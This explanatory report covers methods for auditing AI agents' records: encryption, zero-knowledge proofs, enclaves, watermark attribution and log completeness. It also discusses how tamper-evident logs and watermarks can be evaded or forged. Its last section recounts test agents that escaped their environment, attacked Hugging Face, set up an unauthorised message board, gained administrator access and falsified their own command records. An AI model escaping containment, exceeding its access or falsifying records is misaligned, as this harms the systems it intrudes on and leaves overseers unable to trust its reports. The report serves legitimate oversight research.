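Splitting a key between two parties is simple. Software generates a random string as long as the key and gives it to the custodian, then combines the string with the key and gives the result to the operator. Neither share alone reveals anything about the key, but the two together restore it. Other methods produce three shares, any two of which are enough to restore the key.

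| Arrangement | Who can open a record | Can the operator block an audit? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator alone | Operator | Yes | One break-in or court order can reach both records and keys |
| Outside custodian | Custodian, if it has the encrypted records | Only by withholding the encrypted records | A dishonest custodian can open everything it has |
| Two shares, both needed | Operator and custodian together | Yes, by withholding its share | One lost share closes the record for good |
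| Three shares, any two enough | Any two of operator, custodian and regulator | Not if the other two agree and have the encrypted records | Two holders can collude |

Schneier and Kelsey call their trusted machine "a huge target" and suggest sharing its starting secret among several machines. They add that such schemes seem to work better for proving that entries are authentic than for keeping them secret.

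The parties should split each event key rather than the master secret. Anyone who reassembled the master secret to answer one request could open the whole log from then on.

Having a custodian hold the keys protects only the stored record. The agent's software has access to each payload before encrypting it, and the firm's mail server and customer database may still hold the same data. The recorder can at least avoid keeping the event keys by encrypting each one with the custodian's *public key*, which can lock data but not unlock it, and then deleting its own unencrypted copy.

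A firm that audits its agents only for internal purposes can keep the keys itself. This works poorly for the bakery's owner, who would depend on the firm to open the email that might prove the firm at fault. Splitting each key into three shares suits that dispute better, because the custodian and the regulator could open the email without the firm's consent.

### Storage and reading

Encryption reduces exposure but not the cost of storing or reviewing records. An encrypted payload takes up at least as much space as the original and is practically impossible to compress. Two copies of the same passage also look different when encrypted under different keys, so an operator that encrypts each event separately loses most of the saving from storing each passage once. That saving was about 90% for LangGraph. To keep it, the operator can remove duplicates first, encrypt each distinct passage under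 its own key, and use each event's key to unlock the keys to that event's passages.

A reviewer who spends 25 minutes reading an unencrypted run will spend the same time on a decrypted one, plus any time it takes to get the keys. A language model also needs the decrypted text, so an operator that had one read every run would have to decrypt every run.

### Proving that an agent kept a rule

A *zero-knowledge proof* lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For some rules, such a proof could show that an agent complied without anyone opening the record.

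Gopalakrishna (2026), in *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents*, built a system that lets one agent prove to another that a private value obeys a rule. In the example, a trading agent has to show that a client's order is no larger than $10 million without revealing that it is for $7.35 million. The software works in cents:

1. It publishes a *commitment* to the amount *v*, which fixes the amount while hiding it. The commitment is C = *v*G + *r*H, where G and H are public points on a mathematical curve and *r* is a secret random number.
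2. The checker computes cap × G − C, which is a commitment to the cap minus *v*. It doesn't need to know *v* to do this.
3. The software proves that *v* and the cap minus *v* are both at least zero and less than 2^32, or about 4.3 billion.

Here the two numbers are 735 million and 265 million, so the proof succeeds. If the order exceeded the cap, the second number would be negative. In this arithmetic, a negative number wraps round to a positive one far outside the range, so the software couldn't produce a valid proof.

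Gopalakrishna reports that a proof took 6.2 milliseconds to produce and 1.0 to check on one processor core, and occupied 608 bytes. Those measurements appear to cover a single range statement, but a check against a cap needs two. Proving both probably takes closer to 12 milliseconds, and the proof probably occupies 672 bytes if the software combines the statements. Both figures are still small compared with those for a model call.

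The system's log contains the commitment, a hash of the proof, the rule version and the result, but not the amount. An auditor can recheck an entry later in one or two milliseconds if someone has kept the proof itself.

Proofs of this kind suit numerical limits, list membership and combinations of these. The firm could in principle prove that a recipient was on an approved list, though Gopalakrishna hasn't yet measured the cost of list checks. Rules that need judgement, such as P3, don't reduce to arithmetic. Proving that a language model ran its computation correctly wouldn't show that its judgement was right, and it is also slow. Gopalakrishna cites about 15 minutes to prove one computation by a model with 13 billion parameters.

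The proof also applies only to the value the software committed to. If a compromised system committed to $7.35 million when the client's real order was for $12.5 million, the proof would still be valid, but its conclusion about the order would be false. The order database can prevent this by signing the commitment. Observers can still see which rule an agent invoked and when, so a burst of order checks would reveal that a client was trading.

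#### Proofs for an outside auditor

*Zero-Knowledge Audit for Internet of Agents* (Jing and Qi, 2025) applies the technique to records of messages between agents. After a session, an agent proves to an outside auditor that its messages had the right format and that it counted each type correctly. The auditor receives the counts and a hash of each message. Jing and Qi also want agents to prove their token counts for billing, but the proof they describe in detail covers only message types and hashes.

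They report an overhead below 4.14%, but describe it in one place as the overhead of producing proofs and in another as the overhead of checking them. Their main test used sessions of eight messages, each at most 64 bytes, which is too short for most emails. They don't mention salting the hashes, and without salt the auditor could guess the content of some messages. The agent chooses which messages to put into the proof, so an auditor can't tell from the proof alone whether it omitted any. The system needs a trusted party to generate its starting parameters, and anyone who kept the secret values from that step could forge proofs. Gopalakrishna's system doesn't need this step.

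A more useful proof for an agent's log would show that a particular event is in the log and complied with a policy, without revealing its payload. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave this for future work. Such a proof would be most useful when the auditor has a specific question. Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, argue that full zero-knowledge auditing of AI systems suits audits on demand, where its guarantees justify the overhead. The proof wouldn't save much reading, because it handles rules that a program can already check from recorded fields, but the operator wouldn't have to show anyone those fields.

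### Attested hardware

A *trusted execution environment*, or *enclave*, is a protected area of a computer whose memory the rest of the machine can't read. When a program starts there, the hardware computes a hash of its code and signs a statement containing that hash. An outsider can compare it with the published program's hash, a process called *remote attestation*. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), the strength of this evidence depends on the hardware, the vendor's signing system and an up-to-date list of approved programs.

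An operator could send its encrypted records and their keys to a checking program that runs in an enclave and releases only a verdict. The auditor would know which program had read the records, and no person would have to read them. The program could include a language model that judges P3, which a zero-knowledge proof of a numerical limit could not.

*Attestable Audits* (2025) applies a similar idea to safety tests of AI models. Its prototype was slow and expensive, partly because it ran the model on ordinary processors. The paper estimates that a version on suitable graphics chips could reduce the overhead to about five times the normal cost. Users also have to trust the hardware vendor, in this case Amazon. Running the audit on several vendors' hardware would let each party choose whom to trust, but a single broken enclave could then leak the data.

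Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, tested enclaves on working agents. Their aim was to let a developer prove, without revealing the agent's private instructions, that a published safety filter had run on each response. Running the agent and the filter in an enclave made them 25% to 38% slower. Each signed statement took another 98 milliseconds to produce and 5 to check. The machine cost $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times as much as a small ordinary one, or about $1,700 a year if it ran continuously. That is far less than the $30,000 that the operator in the earlier example would spend on human readers.

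Starting up can take longer. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) reports that attesting the platform took 8.3 seconds, the model 15.6 seconds and the agent 1.6 seconds. Attesting a user's input and output added about 200 milliseconds. Operators can reduce many of these delays by reusing earlier attestation statements.

A signed statement shows that the filter ran, but not that its verdict was right. Llama Guard 3, one of the filters Jin and colleagues used, caught only 54% of the unsafe content in their test, and 41% of its alarms were false. A dishonest developer could also study the published filter to find ways past it.

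Attestation doesn't show whether the program received the right data. Some cloud enclaves have no network connection, so their data passes through a host machine that the operator may control. Gopalakrishna's solution is an encrypted connection from the source database directly into the enclave, but he hasn't measured its cost. He has also designed a way to bind an attestation to a zero-knowledge proof so that nobody can replace either one, but has tested it only with simulated attestation.

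For P3, a model in an enclave could read the email and attachment without exposing them to another person. It would still have to judge whether "bakery, north island" was enough for the consultant to identify a customer, and the enclave would contain no record of what the consultant already knew.

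## Working out who did what when records are missing

Redaction, hashing and encryption all need a record to work on, but sometimes only the agents' output survives. For example, an employee may paste a draft into a report, a ticketing system may strip everything from a message except its text, or agents from several companies may write a document together without any company having the whole log. *Metadata-light recovery* means working out who did what from what remains when the agents' names, the boundaries between their contributions or the logs are missing.

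When no log entry recorded which agent acted, investigators have to infer it afterwards from the output, and some of their inferences will be wrong. They also can't recover anything that left no trace in the output. If a manager refused to approve an email and the agent sent it anyway, the email's text would not show the refusal.

### Implicit execution tracing

The evidence for recovery in *Auditable Agents* comes from one method, *implicit execution tracing* (IET) . Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Only the Final Text Survives*, give each agent its own *watermark*, a statistical pattern in its choice of words that software can detect with the right key. The agents apply the watermark as they write, so an operator has to prepare for the loss of its logs in advance. Writing works like this:

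1. Each agent has a secret key. The auditor holds a registry that lists every agent's key and the way its model splits text into tokens.
2. Before an agent writes a token, its model gives every token in its vocabulary a score. A higher score makes the model more likely to choose that token.
3. The software uses the agent's key and the preceding token to shuffle the vocabulary. It slightly raises the scores at some positions in the shuffled list and lowers others, and the model then chooses as usual.

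Later, the auditor's software needs only the text and the registry:

1. For each token *j* and each agent *a* in the registry, it repeats the shuffle and looks up a value *x*ⱼ(*a*), which is positive if that agent's key favoured the token and negative if it didn't.
2. It averages these values over a sliding window of 64 tokens, or about 48 English words. The result is *f*(*t*, *a*) = (*x*ₜ(*a*) + … + *x*ₜ₊₆₃(*a*)) / 64. The key of the agent that wrote the passage gives a small positive average, and the other keys give roughly zero.
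3. It subtracts the second-highest average from the highest to get the leading agent's margin. Where one agent takes over from another, the window contains both agents' words and the margin shrinks.
4. It adds up how far the margin has strayed from its mean since the last boundary. If the total passes a threshold, the software places a new boundary where the total is furthest from zero. This step is called *change-point detection*.
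5. It assigns each segment between two boundaries to the agent with the highest score there.

The window's length is a compromise, because short windows are noisy and long ones blur the boundaries. In a test with four agents, the software attributed 86% of tokens correctly with 64-token windows and 81% with 16-token windows. With 256-token windows, two runs of the same test gave 64% and 77%.

IET has to change the model's scores, so a firm that rents its model through an API would usually need the vendor's help. The watermark might also make the agents worse at their work. Nian and colleagues found no significant change on two sets of 100 maths problems, but sets that small can't rule out a loss of several percentage points.

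### Results on intact text

The main test used groups of four, five or six agents in three arrangements. In a chain, each agent passes its work to the next. In a star, every agent deals with one central agent, and in a tree, the agents form branches. Every agent ran on the same small model, Llama 3.1 8B, and the tracing software had access only to the combined text. The table shows the lowest and highest scores across the nine combinations of group size and arrangement, each with 484 examples.

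| Method | Tokens attributed to the right agent | Segment overlap | Similarity of order |
|---|---|---|---|
| IET | 0.818–0.867 | 0.814–0.843 | 0.912–0.949 |
| KGW, an older watermark, with one key per agent | 0.786–0.827 | 0.652–0.709 | 0.399–0.617 |
| Comparison with typical text from each agent, no watermark | 0.729–0.766 | 0.579–0.637 | 0.777–0.834 |
| GPT-5 mini guessing from the text, no watermark | 0.192–0.321 | 0.110–0.191 | Not measured |

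For each agent, segment overlap is the number of tokens the software correctly attributed to that agent, divided by the number that the agent wrote or the software attributed to it, counting each token once. If an agent wrote 100 tokens and the software attributed 100 to it, 90 of them correctly, the overlap is 90/110, or 0.82. The order score compares the software's account of which agent followed which with the true sequence, and a score of 1 is a perfect match.

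IET attributed about five in six tokens correctly, which is good enough for long passages. The older watermark was only two to seven percentage points less accurate on tokens, so most of the benefit seems to come from giving each agent its own key. The method without a watermark also did fairly well, which suggests that agents with different roles write differently enough to give some evidence of who wrote what.

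The order score covers only the order of passages in the finished text, and Nian and colleagues stress that this order needn't match how the agents communicated. If two agents worked in parallel, their passages would still appear one after the other.

### Naming the agent at fault

*Auditable Agents* also reports that IET scored between 21.5% and 24.5% under "full identity removal", against at most 4.2% for the baselines. These figures are much lower than the 82–87% in the main test because they come from a harder task on a different collection of transcripts. Removing the agents' names doesn't explain the difference, because the software didn't have them in the main test either.

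A language model, again Llama 3.1 8B, read transcripts of failed runs and tried to identify the agent whose mistake caused each failure. It used three methods: reading the whole transcript at once, going step by step, and repeatedly halving the part it searched. The researchers then damaged the transcripts, used IET to restore what they could, and had the model try again. The table shows how often it named the right agent.

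| Transcript | Without IET | With IET |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 35.2–54.3% | 33.1–54.2% |
| Agents' names removed | 0–4.2% | 21.5–24.5% |
| Boundaries between turns scrambled | 24.5–33.5% | 35.3–37.0% |

The baselines were bound to fail because the researchers had relabelled every agent as "Agent". Intact transcripts are a fairer comparison, and with them the model found the culprit only 33% to 54% of the time. IET recovered between 45% and 65% of that performance. The remaining loss comes from both IET restoring names incorrectly and the model misidentifying the culprit. A stronger model would probably misidentify the culprit less often.

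Small score differences on this test mean little. The step-by-step method scored 37.0% on transcripts with scrambled boundaries and 33.1% on intact ones, even though scrambling a transcript shouldn't make it easier to understand.

### Redacted, translated and unmarked text

Nian and colleagues also replaced names, email addresses and phone numbers in the main test's transcripts with placeholders. The scores hardly changed, apart from a small drop with six agents arranged in a star or a tree. The shuffle depends only on the key and the preceding token, so changing a token affects only its own value and the next token's. An operator could therefore redact an email before showing it to an auditor, who could still trace its author.

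Other changes reduced token accuracy more. With four agents in a chain, translating the text into French and back reduced it by 2.4%, translating it into Chinese and back by 5.3%, and replacing a tenth of the segments with unmarked text by 5.6%. The researchers gave the software the true boundaries in these tests, so losses in practice could be larger.

IET always assigns a segment to one of the registered agents, so if a person added an unmarked paragraph, the software would still name an agent as its author. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Level Attribution of Multi-Mode LLM Watermarks*, studied documents that mix marked and unmarked text. If a test for one key raises a false alarm on 5% of unmarked tokens, testing *K* keys raises at least one false alarm on 1 − 0.95^*K* of them, which is 9.8% with two keys and 80.6% with 32. A stricter threshold solves this but misses many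 marked tokens, so they propose also using evidence from neighbouring tokens.

These figures are for single tokens, and IET's averages over 64 tokens are much less noisy. Adding eight unused keys to a registry of four reduced IET's accuracy only from 0.863 to 0.860. But registered agents wrote all the text in that test, so the test doesn't show how often IET would attribute a person's words to an agent.

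### The disputed email

Suppose three agents had worked on the email about late payments. One summarised the customer records, another drafted the message and a third edited it. The firm has lost its logs, but the consultant still has the email, which includes the line "bakery, north island, ninety days overdue".

That line is far shorter than 64 tokens, so IET can't reliably attribute it on its own. If it sits in a long paragraph by one agent, IET can probably identify that agent. But if the drafting agent copied the line from the first agent's summary, the words may still have the first agent's watermark. The auditor would then learn which agent wrote the words, but not which agent decided to send them to an outsider.

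The most sensitive details also tend to have the weakest watermark. Zhou and colleagues show for a related watermark that a token gives hardly any evidence if the model was almost certain to choose it. This applies to a customer's name or account number once the agent has decided to mention it. The attached spreadsheet might have no watermark at all if ordinary software produced it from the database.

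P1, the rule on prior approval, and P2 stay undecidable because the email's text doesn't show whether a manager approved it, as P1 requires, or whether a sanitising step ran, as P2 requires. *Auditable Agents* acknowledges that recovery can't check policies or repair altered records. A reviewer can still judge P3, the rule against identifying customers, by reading the email, which doesn't require IET.

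### Whether recovery eases the privacy objection

Recovery lets a firm find out which agent wrote a passage without storing the run. The registry needs only a short entry for each agent, with no customer data.

However, IET replaces one of the least intrusive records in the log. An entry recording which agent drafted the email takes up a few dozen bytes and doesn't mention a customer. The privacy objection is mainly about payloads, and IET needs one because it works on the email's text. A firm that has deleted its copy has to get the text from the consultant.

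The watermark also lets anybody with the registry test a text found anywhere and learn which agent probably wrote it. The firm can delete a log after 30 days, but it can't remove the watermark from copies that other people hold. It could destroy the key to make the watermark unreadable, but then nobody could use the watermark to trace the text.

When each agent has its own key, the watermark identifies software, which is fairly harmless. But Zhou and colleagues note that a model provider may give each user a different key. If a memo with such a watermark leaked, it could expose the employee who requested the memo, who might not know the watermark was there. An operator that uses IET to protect privacy should therefore assign keys to agents, not people.

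The registry is a sensitive record too, because IET uses the same key to write a watermark and to detect it. An auditor or a thief with the registry could produce text that points to an innocent agent. Zeng, Gao and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *TrajMark* that their method for marking coding agents has the same weakness, since anyone with the key can produce a valid mark for any owner. Nian and colleagues numbered the agents' watermarks upwards from 42 in their experiments, but a real registry would need long random keys that nobody could guess.

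### Deliberate removal

An operator with something to hide could have another model rewrite the text before an auditor sees it. Nian and colleagues treat deliberate removal and forgery as outside their scope and say that the signal weakens as rewriting gets heavier. *Auditable Agents* lists attacks on the signal as an open problem. The evidence therefore supports using IET when records are lost by accident, but not in disputes where someone wants to hide who wrote the text.

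Most later work puts the watermark in what agents do instead of the text they produce. *AgentMark* (2026) points out that text watermarks give no direct evidence of how an agent planned its actions. Gao, Li and colleagues (2026) add in *TRACE* that a log stores decisions as structured tool calls, so it omits most of the words that would have held a watermark.

Some of these marks survive tampering better than others. Gao and colleagues use two marks. The first affects which action the agent chooses, and they could still detect it after deleting 70% of the steps. The second affects how many entries follow each decision, so rewriting those entries can't change it. However, their attacker could not delete the entries for the decisions. An attacker who combined deletion with rewriting could defeat both marks, but would badly damage the log.

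Renaming an agent's tools can defeat a watermark that depends on their exact names. In *Semantic Behavioral Watermarking*, Ji, Wan and colleagues (2026) rewrote the names and descriptions of tools, then tested batches of 20 runs for watermarks at a 1% false-alarm rate. They detected watermarks based on exact names in 5–17% of batches, and watermarks based on groups of similar tools in 49–66%. Detection of the second kind fell to 21–34% when they also deleted 30% of the steps. Forgery was only partly preventable, since an attacker who replayed sequences from genuine runs could pass as the owner in 76–98% of attempts.

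In *Is This Your Agent?*, Zhong, Cheng and colleagues (2026) put a mark carrying an agent's identity code in the sentences where the agent announces its next step. They recovered 98.5% of the code's bits normally and 95.2% after simulated attacks, compared with the 50% that guessing would give.

All these methods need a surviving log of actions, so none would help if the consultant's email were the only evidence. Zeng and colleagues say hash chains and signed logs are still preferable wherever a trusted logger can produce them.

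In *Who Owns This Agent?*, Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) propose a way to trace a misbehaving agent without a watermark. An investigator places a distinctive phrase where the agent will read it, then asks the company hosting the agent's model to search its logs for the phrase. This can lead to the account behind the agent, but only if the company has kept those logs.

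## Missing records and who controls the rest

Every technique for making records cheaper or more private requires someone, usually the operator, to decide what to keep, hide or unlock. The firm in the email case could leave refused approvals out of its log to save space. It could redact the recipient's address to protect the consultant, or use a customer's erasure request to delete an entry that incriminates the firm. If it encrypts its records and holds the keys, it could lose a key, making those records unreadable.

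Saving money and protecting privacy are legitimate reasons to keep fewer records, so a firm can also use them as plausible excuses for leaving out evidence of wrongdoing, and the gap in the records looks the same either way. Setting the recording rule before a run starts prevents this abuse only if someone outside the firm can check that the firm followed the rule.

### Why a verified log can be incomplete

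Hash chains and signatures protect only the integrity of the entries in a log. An auditor who suspects a cover-up also needs *completeness*, which means that the software recorded every relevant event. If the agent sends an email and nothing logs it, there is no entry to hash, and every check on the other entries still passes.

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this on coding-agent *harnesses*, the programs that run an agent, call tools for it and usually write its log. They added a hash chain to the log of one harness, aider, and then made aider falsify the log. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The hash chain still passed verification in all 28 runs.

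Logs can also lose events unintentionally. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts one tool call per turn. If the model sends three at once, SWE-agent rejects the reply, asks for a single call, and records neither the reply nor the rejection. In 19 of 28 runs with one model, it rejected replies without recording them, either for this reason or for one other. If the agent had tried to email customer data to a stranger in one of the rejected calls, the log wouldn't show it.

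Readers often miss such gaps. Dai and colleagues made one change to each of 115 logs, then asked models and people whether each log had been altered. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 49% of the altered logs and 5% of the originals. Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 85% of the altered logs, but also 42% of the originals. Majority votes among three people flagged 37% of the altered logs and 10% of the originals. The researchers had refined the changes until a strong model couldn't pick out the altered copy, so clumsier tampering would be easier to spot.

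Dai and colleagues also looked at 16 agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it. Language models made these judgements by reading the source code, and two models from different vendors agreed on 15 of the 16. Bindschaedler and colleagues state that completeness is not a goal of their recorder, which protects only the events that reach it.

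### Naming the records before checking a claim

Zhao starts from the operator's claim instead of its log. Nobody can check "a person approves every external email" as it stands, because the sentence doesn't fix which emails, which rule or whose records count. Under Zhao's definition, a claim is *auditable* when somebody has specified four things before any check begins:

- the policy and its version;
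- the actions and the period that the claim covers;
- the records that would settle it, which the auditor must be able to obtain, and who writes each one;
- the rule for reaching a verdict.

The idea comes from professional assurance work, where, before accepting a job, an auditor asks whether the criteria are suitable and the evidence can be obtained.

Zhao rewrites the firm's claim to cover every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026. Each must comply with version 3 of a policy much like P1, which requires a signed-in person to approve, before the email is sent, a grant naming the recipient and the attachment's hash. The evidence is the agent's log, the authorization server's log of grants, and the mail gateway's log of deliveries. The new claim is narrower because it leaves out emails without attachments and lets a person approve several documents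 for one recipient at once.

Zhao then follows the claim through five states of evidence, using invented records. States B, C and D are the emails that illustrated the three verdicts earlier:

| State | Evidence | Finding | Effect on the March claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The agent's list of tools and its approval settings | Nothing about any particular email | Undecidable |
| B | All three logs agree on recipient and attachment, and the server recorded a prior approval | This email complied | Every other email still needs a match |
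| C | The agent's log has a click in its chat window, the gateway has a delivery, and the complete server log has no grant | This email broke the policy | Contradicted |
| D | The agent's log names no grant, and the server's log for that hour is lost | This email is undecidable | No support until somebody resolves it |
| E | The agent's signed log verifies and lists three emails, but the gateway delivered four | The fourth email is undecidable | No support until somebody resolves it |

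The settings in State A let the agent email any address, although its task involves only one outside lawyer. That permission is worth fixing, but it isn't evidence of what the agent did in March.

State E is a small example of the completeness problem. The agent may have sent the fourth email by a route it didn't log, its log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. The server has no grant for that email, but Zhao doesn't call it a violation, because the policy covers only emails that the agent sent. If the gateway had logged which program connected to it, the auditor could probably tell whether the agent sent the email.

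### Three conditions for supporting a claim

Zhao derives three conditions from the following argument. Suppose the agent sent two approved emails and logged both. In another possible history, it also sent a third, unapproved email and didn't log it. The log is the same in both histories, but the claim that the agent sent only approved emails is true in the first and false in the second. Any rule that uses only this log and never gives a wrong verdict must therefore return "undecidable".

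To support a claim about every email, an auditor needs evidence that no violation went unrecorded, such as the log of a gateway that every external email must pass through. The auditor then compares that log with the agent's log, looking for emails that appear in only one of them.

The authorization condition requires an independent record showing that a person approved the action together with the arguments that determine its effect. A record of approval to "send an email" doesn't show whether the person approved writing to the consultant or to a newspaper.

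An auditor also has to test completeness separately from integrity, because an email that the agent never logged changes neither the signed entries nor an outside checkpoint of them.

Disproving a claim is therefore easier than supporting it. One unapproved email and a complete server log are enough to contradict the March claim, but supporting it requires records that would have shown any violation. Zhao proves only that the conditions are necessary, and hasn't tested the method on real records.

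The proofs assume that the audited party may leave actions out but never invents them. Dai and colleagues made a harness invent sentences, so this assumption can fail. A firm is unlikely to forge evidence against itself, so a finding that a claim is contradicted is fairly reliable. An invented entry that helps the firm is a bigger worry. If the log contained a sanitising step that never ran, P2 would be judged "comply" unless the auditor had a separate record of the sanitiser.

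Zhao also counts a record as independent if the agent and the team that runs it can't change it. In the worked case, the mail gateway and the authorization server belong to the same firm as the agent's team. Their logs would let the firm's auditors check that team, but would be less reassuring to the bakery's owner, whose dispute is with the whole firm.

### What a second record reveals

Dai and colleagues measured how well an independent record works. They logged everything at two points a harness can't avoid, its traffic with the model and the processes and files on its machine. They then compared this outside *ledger* with the harness's own log. Anything missing from the log was an omission, and anything found only in the log was an invention or a change.

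The comparison caught all 28 false logs that had passed aider's hash chain. In a later test on 84 new runs, with rules the researchers had fixed in advance, it caught 64 of 66 planted changes and raised no false alarms. On another 115 logs it caught 109 changes, but it wrongly flagged 37 of the originals until the researchers added exceptions after seeing the results. A model that knew the rules got 35 false entries past the check by repeating genuine sentences from the same log. A stricter rule stopped all 50 of its later attempts but wrongly flagged two of 21 genuine logs from one harness. All the tasks were coding jobs of seven minutes or less.

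This protection requires a ledger that holds 1.08 times as much data as the logs it checks, and the version the researchers stored held 2.78 times as much. A full second record therefore at least doubles the stored payloads and puts the copy in another system with its own staff and weaknesses. Zhao leaves privacy out of the analysis but asks readers to discuss what privacy obligations an independent record would create.

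The answer depends on what the operator claims. Checking P1 requires the gateway to record only the time, the sending program, the recipient and the attachment's hash. Mail systems commonly log most of this already, so the second record reveals little more about the consultant and nothing readable about the customers. To show that an agent's whole log is complete, the operator would need something like the full ledger, including every customer row the agent sent to the model.

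As a compromise, the second system could keep only a keyed hash of each message, which would let the auditor detect a missing or changed message without reading it. Dai and colleagues compared the text itself, so their results don't show how well hashes would work.

The model provider may also have copies of the model calls. Dai and colleagues retrieved one provider's stored copies of 708 calls, and all of them matched the ledger exactly. The operator can't alter those copies, so the provider is a good independent source. But this evidence isn't available if the operator has a zero-data-retention agreement, because the provider then keeps no copies.

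### Institutions that limit the operator's control

No single arrangement prevents an operator from hiding what its agent did. The five below stop different kinds of abuse:

| Arrangement | What it prevents | What the operator can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint held by an outside party | Rewriting old entries | Leave events out, or refuse to open the payloads |
| Schema agreed with an auditor in advance | Dropping an inconvenient field and claiming that nobody needed it | Fail to write the entries it promised |
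| Attested gateway | Secretly changing the program that writes the second log | Use a route that avoids the gateway |
| Role-based access | Readers seeing more data than their job requires | Decide who gets which role |
| Access for the person affected | Keeping an action secret from the person it harmed | Supply a summary that omits the damaging part |

Whether an operator needs an outside checkpoint depends on who distrusts whom. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain enough for internal audits if it is kept in storage that nobody can overwrite.

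An agreed schema changes what the operator gains from a missing record. If losing a log leads only to an "undecidable" verdict, an operator that broke a rule is better off without the log. Zhao leaves readers to discuss whether a missing record should ever count as a violation. Even if it doesn't, a contract could separately penalize the operator for losing any record it had promised to keep.

A gateway works only if the agent can't avoid it. In the 84-run test, Dai and colleagues confined each run to a network whose only exit was their logging program, and no other outside connection succeeded. This setup fits Surapani and colleagues' argument that software should authorise each tool call when the agent makes it, instead of relying on a broad permission granted at the start. Dai and colleagues still had to assume that the operator was honest. An attested gateway would rely less on that assumption,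 because outsiders could check which program was writing the second log.

Access rules determine who sees the records an operator has kept. Shi and DiFranzo point out that a single trace rarely suits every reader. Developers need each step and error, while auditors need policy versions, permissions and human decisions. They recommend separate views linked to the same action identifier and source record. Without that link, an outsider cannot check a summary against the record it came from.

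The small record an affected outsider needs should carry the same identifier, so that the bakery's owner could tie a complaint to one email. Public accounts of agents rarely describe how anyone would then check or repair the action. Of the 63 documents Shi and DiFranzo examined, only four clearly described a check by someone independent of the agent, and two clearly described a way to undo or repair an action.

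### The Hugging Face investigation

One investigation shows why it matters who selects the records. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its models when some of the agents escaped their test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate on its premises for a total of six days. Two came from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the records they received.

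Their two main sources were transcripts of individual agents, including the agents' written reasoning, and a copy of a message board that the agents had set up without permission. The investigators concluded that about 1,200 agents had used the board and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. OpenAI supplied the records in stages:

| Visit | Transcripts | Message board | Test of completeness |
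|---|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 200 more | About 150,000 entries, then all 1.2 million late on the last day | None yet |
| 5–6 August | The same 285 or so | The same 1.2 million entries | Writer found for 3 of 15 messages about the attack |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 in total | The same 1.2 million entries | Agent identified for 99 of 100 messages |

OpenAI had chosen the early transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, and they covered only a minority of the relevant activity. The investigators discovered this by drawing random messages from the board and checking whether the transcripts included the agents that wrote them. When they asked for broader data on 3 August, OpenAI preferred to continue with the existing transcripts because reconstructing the rest would take substantial extra time. OpenAI later repeated the test on a larger sample and estimated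 that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity. It then provided about 1,200 transcripts found with a simple search for the board's name, some of which the investigators already had.

In the final test, Wijk and colleagues traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that wrote them and believed they had found the agent behind another six. They estimate that their records held a little over 90% of the activity on the board. Zhao recommends this comparison, in which the board serves as a second record. The board wasn't independent, however, because the same agents wrote on it and OpenAI supplied both sources. Agents had also gained administrator access to the system that hosted the board by 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied it. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had changed the board in any important way, but couldn't rule it out.

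Most of the transcripts lacked some activity, partly because the agents' environments had reset. None had exact times for individual actions, so the investigators reconstructed them and checked their method against 20 exact times from OpenAI. In over 7% of transcripts, an agent had deliberately made the record show a different command from the one that ran. All the cases the investigators found were small experiments, but they might have missed more skilful forgeries.

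OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and the investigators saw no sign of redaction. But OpenAI had deactivated the internal research model behind about 95% of the agents, so the investigators couldn't question it, and they couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with over 100 in the private version, and withheld details of how the main model was trained and used. The usual reason was intellectual property rather than privacy. The investigators state that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, but readers can't verify this.

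The agreed scope excluded the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, how the behaviour had arisen in training, and whether it belonged to a wider pattern. The investigators also didn't check the claims in OpenAI's report. OpenAI separately engaged outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings.

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators relied on AI agents to read them, using about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI. That is roughly $300 per transcript, although the credits also paid for work on the message board. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They made errors and sometimes described the attackers' conduct too charitably. The investigators noticed no lies but weren't confident they would have caught them.

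METR has argued that a full investigation should also look for root causes, which could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The researchers took no payment for this shorter investigation and stand by their conclusions. But they admit that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some of their drafting and redaction choices.

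On the forum LessWrong, a reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* criticised OpenAI for imposing restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The reader wanted outsiders to have the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash, and suggested making it compulsory for serious incidents. The case gives some support to compulsory access. The visit was originally planned to last two days, and the investigators got nearly complete records only because OpenAI invited them back twice. An operator with more to hide could have stopped after the first visit, when the investigators had about 285 transcripts and could not yet tell how much was missing.
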